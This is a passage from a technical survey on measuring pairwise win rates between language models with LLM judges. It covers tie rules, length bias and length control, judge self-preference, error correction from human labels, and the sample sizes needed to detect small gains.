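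Averaging the verdicts from both answer orders removes the chance effect of which answer comes first, but it requires twice as many judgments. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, does this. Shaik and colleagues tried to reduce the number of judgments by using a judge's internal activity before its first verdict to predict whether that verdict would flip when the answers were swapped. Given one pair that would flip and one that would not, their method identified the one that would flip 62% to 85% of the time on JudgeBench. That might let a developer repeat only the doubtful comparisons, but it requires access to the judge's internals, which companies do not provide for closed models.

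Jindal and colleagues count a win only when both orders favour the same model, and treat everything else as a tie worth half a win. If the judge must always pick one of the two answers, this gives the same score as averaging the results from the two orders. The scores can differ when the judge can declare ties or report probabilities. If a model wins in one order and ties in the other, averaging gives it 0.75 and Jindal and colleagues' rule gives it 0.5, so their rule usually pulls scores towards 50%. They also report a stricter version in which two judges must both favour a model in both orders. On their two datasets, this version gave 63.1% and 61.4%, lower than either judge gave alone.

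Huo and colleagues instead discard inconsistent pairs. In the example above, discarding turns a 5-point gain into 7.1 points because the margin of 10 wins is spread over 70 prompts instead of 100. If half of all pairs were inconsistent, a 2-point gain would become 4 points. The discarded prompts are not a random sample. Shaik and colleagues found that their judges' first verdicts were right on 60–69% of the JudgeBench pairs whose verdicts did not flip but only 47–51% of those whose verdicts did, so discarding removes comparisons on which the judge is little better than a guess. The resulting score covers only prompts on which the judge was consistent, and a paper that uses it needs to state how many pairs were dropped.

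Averaging both orders is the best default: it keeps every prompt and gives two equal models 50%.

### How the tie rule changes the headline

Suppose a judge compares a trained model with a reference model on 100 prompts and reports 30 wins for the trained model, 20 losses and 50 ties. How the developer counts the ties affects both the trained model's score and the score that would mean "no difference". Two equal models with the same number of ties would each win 25 times.

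| Tie rule | Calculation | Score | Score for two equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie as half a win | (30 + 25) / 100 | 55% | 50% |
| Ties dropped | 30 / 50 | 60% | 50% |
| Only wins counted | 30 / 100 | 30% | 25% |
| Win or tie | (30 + 50) / 100 | 80% | 75% |

If *t* is the percentage of ties, two equal models score (100 − *t*)/2 when only wins count and (100 + *t*)/2 under "win or tie". So a score of 30% can be an improvement when only wins count, and a score of 70% can be a decline under "win or tie". Once we subtract the equal-model score, three of the rules give the same 5-point gain. Dropping ties gives 10 points because it divides the gain by the share of comparisons that were not ties.

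Huo and colleagues' formula discards inconsistent pairs, then divides the number of wins by all the remaining comparisons, including those that the judge consistently called ties. If 70 comparisons remain, with 33 wins, 23 losses and 14 ties, the trained model scores 47.1% despite winning more often than it loses. Two equal models with the same number of ties would score 40%. Because ties lower the score, a result above 50% is stronger evidence than usual, but one slightly below 50% could easily be mistaken for a failure.

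The rule for counting ties matters little when ties are rare. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compares AI research agents by their numerical scores on each task and counts a tie as a win for neither. Only 4 of 168 pairs tied on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on another, so two equally good agents would each win about 48.8% of comparisons on the first and 48.4% on the second, rather than 50%.

In human evaluations of language models, ties are more common. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* finds a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models, rising to 21.1% when the two models are close, as a trained model and its starting model often are. At 21.1%, dropping ties would turn a 2-point gain into about 2.5 points. The 50% in the example is therefore high for human judges, but some automatic methods exceed it. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge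 that scored each answer separately used only about 20 different values, and about 67% of pairs tied. Dropping those ties would about triple the apparent gain. In the same study, asking for a direct choice between two answers reduced the tie rate to 3.9%.

The same choice arises in rankings built from many pairs of models. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the simple method of adding half of each model's ties to its wins before fitting the Bradley–Terry model. It also describes two older extensions, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson, in which a tie is a separate outcome that becomes less likely as the gap in strength grows. These extensions treat frequent ties as evidence that two models are close in strength.

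Judges sometimes return a verdict that the evaluation software can't read. *LaoBench* asks the judge once more and records a tie if the second verdict is also unreadable. Counting these failures as losses for the evaluated model would push its score below 50% even against an equal opponent.

### What a paper needs to report

Haldar and colleagues' description of their AlpacaEval comparison is more complete than most of the examples here, with the random seed, the length limit and the dated version of the judge, but it doesn't give the order in which the judge saw the answers. A win rate is readable only if the paper states:

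- the source and number of the prompts, and how the developer kept them out of training and model selection;
- the exact versions of the evaluated model and the reference;
- the temperature and any other sampling settings, the random seed, the length limit and the number of answers per prompt;
- the judge's exact version, temperature and instructions, and whether it returned a choice, a grade or a probability;
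- whether answer order was fixed, random or reversed for every pair, and how many verdicts changed on reversal;
- the tie rule, with the number of wins, losses, ties, discarded pairs and unreadable verdicts, from which anyone can recalculate the score under a different rule.

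## Allowing for the judge's preferences and errors

Showing each pair of answers in both orders cancels a judge's preference for one position, but not its preference for a feature of one model's answers, such as length. If training makes a model's answers longer and the judge favours long answers, the win rate rises in both orders, whether or not the answers improved. A judge may also favour answers that resemble its own, and it makes mistakes. Any of these can create or hide a gain of a few points.

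### Length bias and the length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues tested how much length could change an AlpacaEval score by adding a request to the prompt, either for as much detail as possible or for a concise answer that kept the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's reference model, scored 50% with no request, 64.3% when asked for detail and 22.9% when asked to be concise. Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% to 24.4% when asked for detail. These changes required no training, so a method that only made answers longer could show a large gain.

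Their correction, the length-controlled win rate, estimates what the score would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. It starts with a logistic regression, which adds up several terms and converts the sum into a probability. For evaluated model *m*, reference *b* and instruction *x*, the predicted probability that *m* wins is

$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b \;+\; \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) +\; (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

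The first term, *θ*<sub>m</sub> − *θ*<sub>b</sub>, is the difference in strength between the two models, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

The length term divides the difference between the two answers' lengths, *ℓ*<sub>m</sub> and *ℓ*<sub>b</sub>, by *s*, the standard deviation of such differences. It then applies the function tanh, which flattens out as the difference grows. The result is 0.76 for one standard deviation and 0.96 for two, so a very large difference counts for little more than a moderate one. The coefficient *φ* measures how strongly length affected the verdicts for this pair of models.

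The last term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other. *γ*<sub>x</sub> is the difficulty of the instruction for the reference, and *ψ* sets how much a model's results change with difficulty.

After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero for every instruction, which removes the length term because tanh(0) is 0. They keep the other two terms at their fitted values and average the resulting probabilities over all 805 instructions. A model compared with itself still scores 50%, and swapping the two models still changes a score of x% to (100 − x)%.

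Suppose that on some instruction the strength term is 0.08, *φ* is 0.3, the instruction term is 0, and the trained model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference's. The sum is 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.76 = 0.31, which gives the trained model a 57.6% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is 0.08 and the chance is 52.0%.

Length control narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's win-rate range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%, but Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points when asked for detail, and an older version of GPT-4 gained 3.6. The detailed answers may have been more useful, but a length-controlled gain of 3 to 5 points can evidently come from a change in style.

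On the leaderboard, the correction mostly helped commercial models, which tended to write less. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the reference's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. A Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were 28% longer, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The Spearman correlation between the AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. A resampling test gave this improvement a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Because the models differ greatly in strength, the correlation is weak evidence that the method gets a 2-point difference right.

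The regression can attribute to length what is really an effect of quality. It estimates *φ* separately for each model, from whether that model wins more often on the prompts where its answers are relatively long. A model that writes longer answers on the topics it handles best would therefore lose some of the credit for their quality. A developer can exploit the same weakness by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their losses to brevity. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Adding a penalty that keeps *φ* small reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

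Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the method only on AlpacaEval, with fairly simple English instructions and one judging prompt, and that it does not correct the judge's other faults. They also say they assume, for simplicity, that people want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. If readers value the extra detail in longer answers, part of the gain the method removes is a real improvement.

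### References of matching length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, match the lengths of the answers before the judge sees them. They had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one in each 200-word range from 0–200 to 800–1,000. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with the reference in the same range. To check the benchmark, they gave GPT-4 three requests about style and collected verdicts from a GPT-4 judge and 25 people who work with language models.

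| Request to GPT-4 | People, original reference | Judge, original reference | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 56.0% | 55.4% |

With the original reference, people gave the concise answers an even lower score than the judge did. From the concise answers to the most elaborate ones, the human score rose by 56 points and the judge's by 54. These readers therefore largely shared the judge's preference for longer answers, and calling it a bias assumes that they were wrong to have it.

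The length-controlled scores differ from the human votes by up to 24 points. Hu and colleagues treat this as a failure of length control, which is partly unfair because people voted on answers of unequal length, while the method estimates a verdict at equal length. The human votes with matched references are a better test, and the length-controlled scores differ from those by 5 to 7 points. Some of that difference may arise because the references are different texts. But on the most elaborate answers, the length-controlled score showed no improvement where the human votes showed a gain of 6 points. A length-controlled score near 50% therefore doesn't prove that a raw gain was all padding.

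Hu and colleagues also measured how much of DPO's benefit came from length, using Tülu 2, a family of open models. DPO lengthened the 7-billion-parameter version's answers from 204 to 283 words on average. Its score rose by 4.7 points against the original reference (3.6% to 8.3%) and by 3.2 points against length-matched ones (5.8% to 9.0%). For the 70-billion-parameter version, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points.

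These scores lie near the bottom of the scale, where the same improvement produces a smaller difference in score. Under the Bradley–Terry conversion, the smaller model's raw and matched gains correspond to direct win rates of about 71% and 62% over its starting model. Length would then account for 9 of the 21 points by which the raw win rate exceeds 50%. The conversion is rough because matching can give the starting model and the wordier trained model different references. DPO improved the answers on both measures, but the raw score overstated the improvement.

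Hu and colleagues think longer answers win because they usually contain more information. When they repeated the same GPT-4 answer three times, its win rate fell below 50%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this more directly by comparing complete answers with padded and shortened versions. Three judges preferred the padded versions, while a fourth, a Claude model, slightly preferred the originals. All four chose the complete answer over the shortened one at least 88% of the time, so even the three that preferred padding could detect missing content.

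*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a bias towards verbosity in all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested, although position bias had almost disappeared. An alignment paper can account for length with little extra work by reporting each model's average answer length, the raw win rate, and a length-controlled or length-matched win rate. If the gain appears only in the raw win rate, readers will know that it depends on answer length and can decide whether to count it as an improvement.

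### Judges that favour their own or similar models

Dubois and colleagues also scored several models with three different judges, always against GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus gave it 28.2%. Mistral Large also scored three other models higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, by about 7 points on average, so self-preference accounts for only about 6 of the 13 extra points it gave itself. All three judges put the models in the same order, and neither Mistral Large nor Claude 3 Opus ranked itself above GPT-4 Turbo.

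Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may rate its own answers highly and be right. Researchers usually address this by comparing how different judges rate the same answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this with medical questions and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. A Qwen model's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, yet Qwen still ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the blind comparison that most papers use offers little protection against it.

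*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured judges' preference for their own model family, in points of win rate, by comparing the score a large model gave a smaller one from its family with the average score from judges of other families. The Gemma judge scored its own family 3.8 points higher than the other judges did and the Llama judge 2.6 points higher, but the Qwen judge scored its own 2.8 points lower. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human scores to remove real differences in quality and found no significant family preference in any of three families. The effect therefore varies with the judge and the task, but it can be as large as the gains many alignment papers report.

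Judges may favour their own outputs more because of similarity than because they recognise their own writing. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews findings that judges favour models that behave like them and text they would themselves have been likely to write. Shared mistakes add to this bias. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on questions with known answers, judges marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider.

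When the reference is the starting model, both sides belong to the same family, so a judge's preference for one family mostly cancels out. The preference can affect the result again if training makes the model more like the judge. This could easily happen when the judge, or a close relative of it, wrote the training answers or labelled the preference pairs. A second judge from an unrelated family is a useful check. If the win rate is 54% with the first judge and 50% with the second, the model may have gained only by imitating the first judge.

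### How judge error shrinks or invents a gain

Length and similarity are two known causes of wrong verdicts, and there are surely others. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes their combined effect with two numbers, taking human preferences as the truth. Sensitivity, *q*<sub>1</sub>, is the probability that the judge picks the evaluated model's answer when people prefer it. Specificity, *q*<sub>0</sub>, is the probability that the judge picks the reference's answer when people prefer that one.

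Let *w* be the true win rate, written as a fraction. The judge can pick the evaluated model's answer correctly, which happens on a share *wq*<sub>1</sub> of prompts, or by mistake, which happens on a share (1 − *w*)(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>). The score that the judge gives on average is the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = w q_1 + (1-w)(1-q_0) = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,w + (1 - q_0)$$

If a judge is right 80% of the time whichever model is better, a true win rate of 60% appears as 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.56, so a 10-point gain looks like 6 points. This error cannot create a gain, because two equal models still score 50%.

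Another judge might have *q*<sub>1</sub> = 0.85 and *q*<sub>0</sub> = 0.75, perhaps because the trained model writes longer answers. If people like the two models equally, the win rate measured with this judge is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.55, which shows a 5-point gain that does not exist.

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula separates the two effects:

$$\text{measured gain} = (q_0 + q_1 - 1) \times \text{true gain} + \frac{q_1 - q_0}{2}$$

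The factor in front shrinks the true gain. The last term adds a false gain or loss equal to half the difference between sensitivity and specificity, so a 4-point difference can turn a true win rate of 50% into a measured 52%. The table applies the formula to five judges.

| *q*<sub>1</sub> | *q*<sub>0</sub> | Score of two equal models | Score when the true win rate is 60% | True win rate behind a score of 52% |
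|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% | 58% | 52.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% | 56% | 53.3% |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 50% | 53% | 56.7% |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 55% | 61% | 45.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 45% | 51% | 61.7% |

A score of 52% can thus mean either a substantial improvement or a clear decline. More prompts would not show which, because the formula already gives the judge's score with unlimited data.

The same split appears when a judge grades each answer separately as a success or a failure. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 shrinks every difference between two systems to 85% of its true size, provided it is equally accurate on both. A real improvement of 4 points would appear as 3.4. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows that when successive versions of a system are close, unequal error matters more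 than shrinkage. There is little true difference to shrink, but the false difference created by unequal error can be as large as ever. The same applies to an alignment paper that reports a small gain over its starting model.

### Correcting the score with human labels

If the two rates are known, we can solve Lee and colleagues' formula for the true win rate:

$$\hat w = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

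Rogan and Gladen introduced this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It requires the judge to do better than chance, meaning that *q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> is more than 1. It corrects the biased judge's score of 55% to (0.55 + 0.75 − 1)/0.60 = 50%.

The size of the correction depends on the raw score as well as the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8% to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. At those rates, the formula turns a raw 5% into about 2% but leaves a raw 20% almost unchanged. The study reports raw and corrected figures side by side, so readers can see how much the correction changes the results.

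To estimate *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>0</sub>, people have to label a calibration set, a sample of comparisons that the judge has also seen. *q*<sub>1</sub> is the share of human-labelled wins that the judge also called wins, and *q*<sub>0</sub> is the share of human-labelled losses that it also called losses. In an example with *q*<sub>1</sub> = 0.9, *q*<sub>0</sub> = 0.7 and a raw score of 30%, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labels to get a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide, even with unlimited judge verdicts. They can narrow the interval somewhat by labelling a few pairs first and then collecting more of whichever type, wins or losses, adds more to the uncertainty.

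That precision is too low to measure a small gain. With the biased judge from the table, two equal models and 200 labels split evenly between wins and losses, their variance formula gives a typical error of 4.7 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 4,400 labels. Using 200 human verdicts without the judge would give a typical error of 3.5 points.

Lee and colleagues prove when the corrected judge does better than human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and even then it does better only when the win rate is within a range around 50%. When both are 90%, that range is 17% to 83%. On Chatbot Arena comparisons involving the small model Alpaca-13B, none of seven judges met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it for GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, so whether a judge meets the condition also depends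 on the task.

They also tested the correction on the Arena win rates of six older models, whose true values ranged from 21% to 85%. In each trial, they used a random tenth of the human votes for calibration and the rest for testing, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The raw scores were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

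The correction improved the ranking of the six models with some judges and worsened it with another. Gemini 3 Flash's raw scores never produced the correct order in 100 trials, while its corrected scores did so in 37. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the number rose from 7 to 40. With GPT-4.1, it fell from 86 to 46, because that judge already ranked the models well and the small calibration set added noise. When 40% of the votes were used for calibration, the correction instead raised GPT-4.1's number from 61 to 75. The closest two models were almost 6 points apart, so the method sometimes misordered models that differed by more than many claimed gains.

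For an alignment paper, a simpler correction is often better. A developer can have people label a random sample of the comparison's prompts, then add the average difference in scores (human minus judge) to the judge's overall score. If the judge's overall score is 55%, and on 200 labelled prompts it chose the trained model 110 times while people chose it 100 times, the corrected score is 55 − 5 = 50%. With the biased judge and two equal models, the typical error is about 3.1 points instead of 4.7. The method also doesn't assume constant error rates, because the sample contains the same mix of prompts as the whole comparison.

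That advantage disappears if the labels come from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues show that the simple difference becomes biased when the calibration set and the test set have different true win rates, while the Rogan–Gladen formula stays accurate as long as *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>0</sub> stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found a similar trade-off with its own calibration method, which needed fewer labels than Rogan–Gladen but was wrong by up to 14 points when the calibration mix changed. The Rogan–Gladen bias stayed below 1 point.

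### Why error rates change between pairs of models

Using old calibration data assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on new comparisons. That is unlikely when the old comparisons were between very different models and the new ones are between a model and a slightly improved version of it. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 chose the better of two answers 66.3% of the time when the difference in quality was small and 94.1% when it was large.

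Suppose a trained model truly wins 56% of comparisons, all of them close. A judge that is right 66.3% of the time will give a measured win rate of 52.0%. If the developer corrects this by assuming the judge is 85% accurate, a figure measured on easier pairs, the result is 52.8%, which recovers less than half of the gain.

The shrinkage also depends on where the improvement occurred. If the trained model is clearly better on 12% of prompts and the two models split the remaining prompts, which are close, evenly, the true win rate is again 56%, but the judge now reports 55.3%. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* proves that when answers are graded separately, the judge's accuracy on the tasks where the two versions differ similarly determines how much the measured difference shrinks.

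Unequal gaps can also create a false gain even when the judge has no preference for length or style. If people prefer each model on half of the prompts, but the trained model's wins are all clear and its losses are all narrow, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.663, and the measured win rate is 63.9%. This figure is wrong as a win rate, which is supposed to count every win equally, although a developer might reasonably welcome a model with large wins and small losses.

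Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that judges look less reliable than they are because most disagreements and inconsistent verdicts come from close pairs, where mistakes do little damage to a ranking of many models. They recommend measuring a judge's reliability separately for close and distant pairs. This is also good advice when measuring a small gain, but mistakes on close pairs can't be treated as minor there, because the whole comparison consists of close pairs.

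Judges can also choose winners where their own scores show almost no difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini's average scores for the two sets of answers differed by 0.19 on a 10-point scale, which was not statistically significant. When forced to choose, it still picked winners, and its choices often changed on repetition. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) discarded 58.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons because GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. They suggest that some of those answers were too similar for an objective choice.

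A judge's stated confidence may not show which verdicts are doubtful. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) asked models to compare passages by relevance to a search. On one test set, a Gemma model's average confidence was 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. The models seldom preferred the worse passage. Most of their errors were ties between passages that differed in relevance.

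*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that sharing one calibration between two models can bias the comparison when the judge's error rates differ between them. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* shows that correcting a new version's score with the old version's error rates undoes the shrinkage but also divides the false difference by *q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1. If that divisor is 0.6, a false gain of 3 points becomes 5. When length or another visible feature causes the error rates to differ, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for short and long answers and combining the corrected results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another estimator that can also use separate rates for different kinds of output. Both approaches divide the human labels into smaller groups, so they need more labels.

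### Agreement between judges and with people

Papers that lack human labels often report how well several judges agree. *MindTailor* (2026) compared answers in emotional-support conversations using GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-4.5 Air as judges. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 66% to 76% of comparisons when a tie counted as a verdict, and on 82% to 91% when neither declared a tie. These rates are at least as high as the agreement between people that *MindTailor* cites from an earlier study of chat answers, which was about 63% with ties and 81% without.

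Judges on a panel may agree because they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied judges that grade answers against written criteria. It examined 84 cases in which a decision model, built to return a choice rather than text, was confidently wrong. In 73 of them, the median verdict of three language-model judges was the same wrong answer. In the study's main comparison, that median never beat the most accurate single judge and fell as much as 12.8 points behind it. The comparison somewhat favored the single judge, because the study chose it using the same data, but the result gives little support to the idea that combining judges removes their errors.

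Rerunning the same judge provides even less evidence. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 300 answers three times each. They gave identical scores all three times on 97.3% and 92.3% of answers, but their correlations with the average score from nine people were only 0.28 and 0.34. The people's scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another. The study shows that a judge can be very consistent and still agree poorly with people, but its correlations are little evidence about current frontier judges, because the judges it tested are old and small and the answers came from a tiny GPT-2 model.

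Agreement with people is the more relevant figure, but a single percentage doesn't show whether the judge's errors favor one model, which is what matters most when the gain is small. When people like two models equally, a judge with *q*<sub>1</sub> = *q*<sub>0</sub> = 0.80 and one with *q*<sub>1</sub> = 0.85 and *q*<sub>0</sub> = 0.75 both agree with people on 80% of comparisons. But the first gives the trained model a win rate of 50%, and the second gives it 55%. A paper therefore needs to report agreement separately for the comparisons people thought the trained model won and those they thought it lost.

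Human labels also have limits. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on each comparison or have a rule for settling disagreements. If two people agree only 81% of the time, a judge that matches a single person's vote on 80% of comparisons may be about as good as another person, and many of its apparent errors are differences in taste. Correcting the judge's win rate against single votes estimates how often an individual would choose the trained model, while correcting it against the majority verdict of several people estimates how often most of them would. The majority figure can be much further from 50%, just as a win rate computed from a judge's choices can be further from 50% than one computed from its probabilities.

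## Computing whether a gain exceeds the noise

Even with a perfect judge, two equally good models would rarely score exactly 50%, because a test uses only some of the prompts users might send and some of the answers each model might give. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies because of this sampling. A gain is good evidence of improvement only if it is large compared with its standard error.

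### The standard error and the 95% margin

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an unlimited pool. The true win rate *w*, expressed here as a fraction, is the average over the whole pool, and the measured win rate estimates it from *n* prompts.

Each prompt gives a result of 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. The result differs from its average by 1 − *w* with probability *w*, and by *w* with probability 1 − *w*. Its variance, the average squared difference, is therefore *w*(1 − *w*)² + (1 − *w*)*w*², which simplifies to *w*(1 − *w*). Averaging over *n* independent prompts divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error is the square root:

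$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}} \approx \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} \quad \text{when } w \text{ is near } 0.5$$

With enough prompts, the measured win rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true win rate in 95% of experiments. This distance is the 95% margin, and the 95% confidence interval extends that far on either side of the measured win rate.

| Prompts | Standard error near 50% | 95% margin |
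|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 9.8 points |
| 300 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 805 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

A win rate of 53% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a 95% confidence interval from 49.6% to 56.4%. This includes 50%, so the two models could be equally good. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many prompts.

Ties reduce the standard error, because a result of one half is never far from the average. If a share *t* of prompts tie and each tie counts as half a win, the variance is *w*(1 − *w*) − *t*/4, where *w* is the score. With 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties, the score is 55% and the variance is 0.2475 − 0.125 = 0.1225, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 5 for the same score without ties. Dropping the ties would raise the score to 60%, but the standard error on the remaining 50 prompts would be 6.9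 points, so the gain is about 1.4 standard errors either way.

Judges that return probabilities also produce results between 0 and 1, for which the win-or-loss formula gives too large a standard error. Miller finds this mistake in the report on Meta's Llama 3 models. Dividing the standard deviation of the actual results by √*n* is the safe method.

The win-or-loss formula is still useful for checking published figures because it gives the largest standard error a score can have. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports a raw AlpacaEval win rate of 16.77% for a Llama 3 model trained with DPO, with a standard error of 1.32 points, which is exactly what the formula gives for 805 win-or-loss verdicts. Another model in the same table has a win rate of 30.43% and a standard error of 1.76 points. The largest possible standard error for 805 verdicts with that average is 1.62 points,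 so either one of the figures is wrong or the score comes from fewer prompts.

The formula also assumes that the results are independent. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, allowing for the related questions raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. A similar mistake is easy to make when a judge sees 805 pairs of answers in both orders. If both orders usually give the same winner, treating the 1,610 verdicts as independent gives a standard error of about 1.2 points when the real one is close to 1.8. Averaging the two verdicts on each prompt and using *n* = 805 avoids this.

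### How many prompts a small gain needs

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the score is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. Two equal models will fail this test, one way or the other, 5% of the time. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real gain. To reach 80% power, the true win rate must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from 50%, since 80% of experiments land no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value. For a direct comparison, Miller's sample-size formula then becomes

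$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\, w(1-w)}{(w-0.5)^2}$$

The last two columns of the table apply it to a judge that is right 80% of the time whichever model is better.

| True win rate | Prompts needed | Average score from the 80% judge | Prompts needed with that judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 50.6% | 54,500 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 51.2% | 13,600 |
| 53% | 2,200 | 51.8% | 6,000 |
| 55% | 780 | 53.0% | 2,200 |
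| 60% | 190 | 56.0% | 540 |

The judge's mistakes shrink the measured gain to 60% of its true size but leave the standard error almost unchanged, so detecting the gain takes nearly three times as many prompts. Correcting the score for the judge's error rates doesn't reduce that number. The correction divides the gain by 0.6, but according to Lee and colleagues' variance formula, it also divides the standard error by 0.6, and uncertainty from the human labels increases the standard error further.

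AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are just enough to reliably detect a gain when the true win rate is 55%. If the true win rate is 52%, an experiment of that size detects the gain only about 20% of the time. When it does, the measured win rate is at least 53.5%, which overstates the 2-point gain by at least 1.5 points.

### Two scores against the same reference

Many papers report only scores against a common reference. If an older method scores 48% and a new one 50% on the same 805 prompts, each score has a standard error of 1.76 points. If we treat the scores as independent, their variances add, so the difference has a standard error of √(1.76² + 1.76²) = 2.5 points. The 2-point difference is 0.8 standard errors, and two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about 42% of the time.

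But the results are not independent, because both methods answered the same prompts. A paired analysis subtracts one method's result from the other's on each prompt, then computes the standard error of those differences. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two methods' results across prompts, and the two scores have about the same standard error,

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \mathrm{SE} \times \sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

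| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | A 2-point difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 points | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

A correlation of 0.5 means that the methods get different results on about 200 of the 805 prompts and both win or both lose on the rest. The new method might win 108 of those 200 and the old one 92, which gives the 2-point difference. That difference is statistically significant only if the correlation is above about 0.83.

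Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured paired standard errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests that mark answers right or wrong. On many of these tests, the standard error of the difference was about the same as that of a single score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' scores. The correlation could be higher for win rates, since a poor reference answer lets both methods win.

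In a worked example, Miller calculates that a paired analysis needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, assuming scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, no randomness in the answers and a correlation of 0.5. This calculation uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference, but the correct value is 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, so about 730 questions would be enough. Scores recorded only as wins or losses vary more and would need about 2,200 questions at the same correlation.

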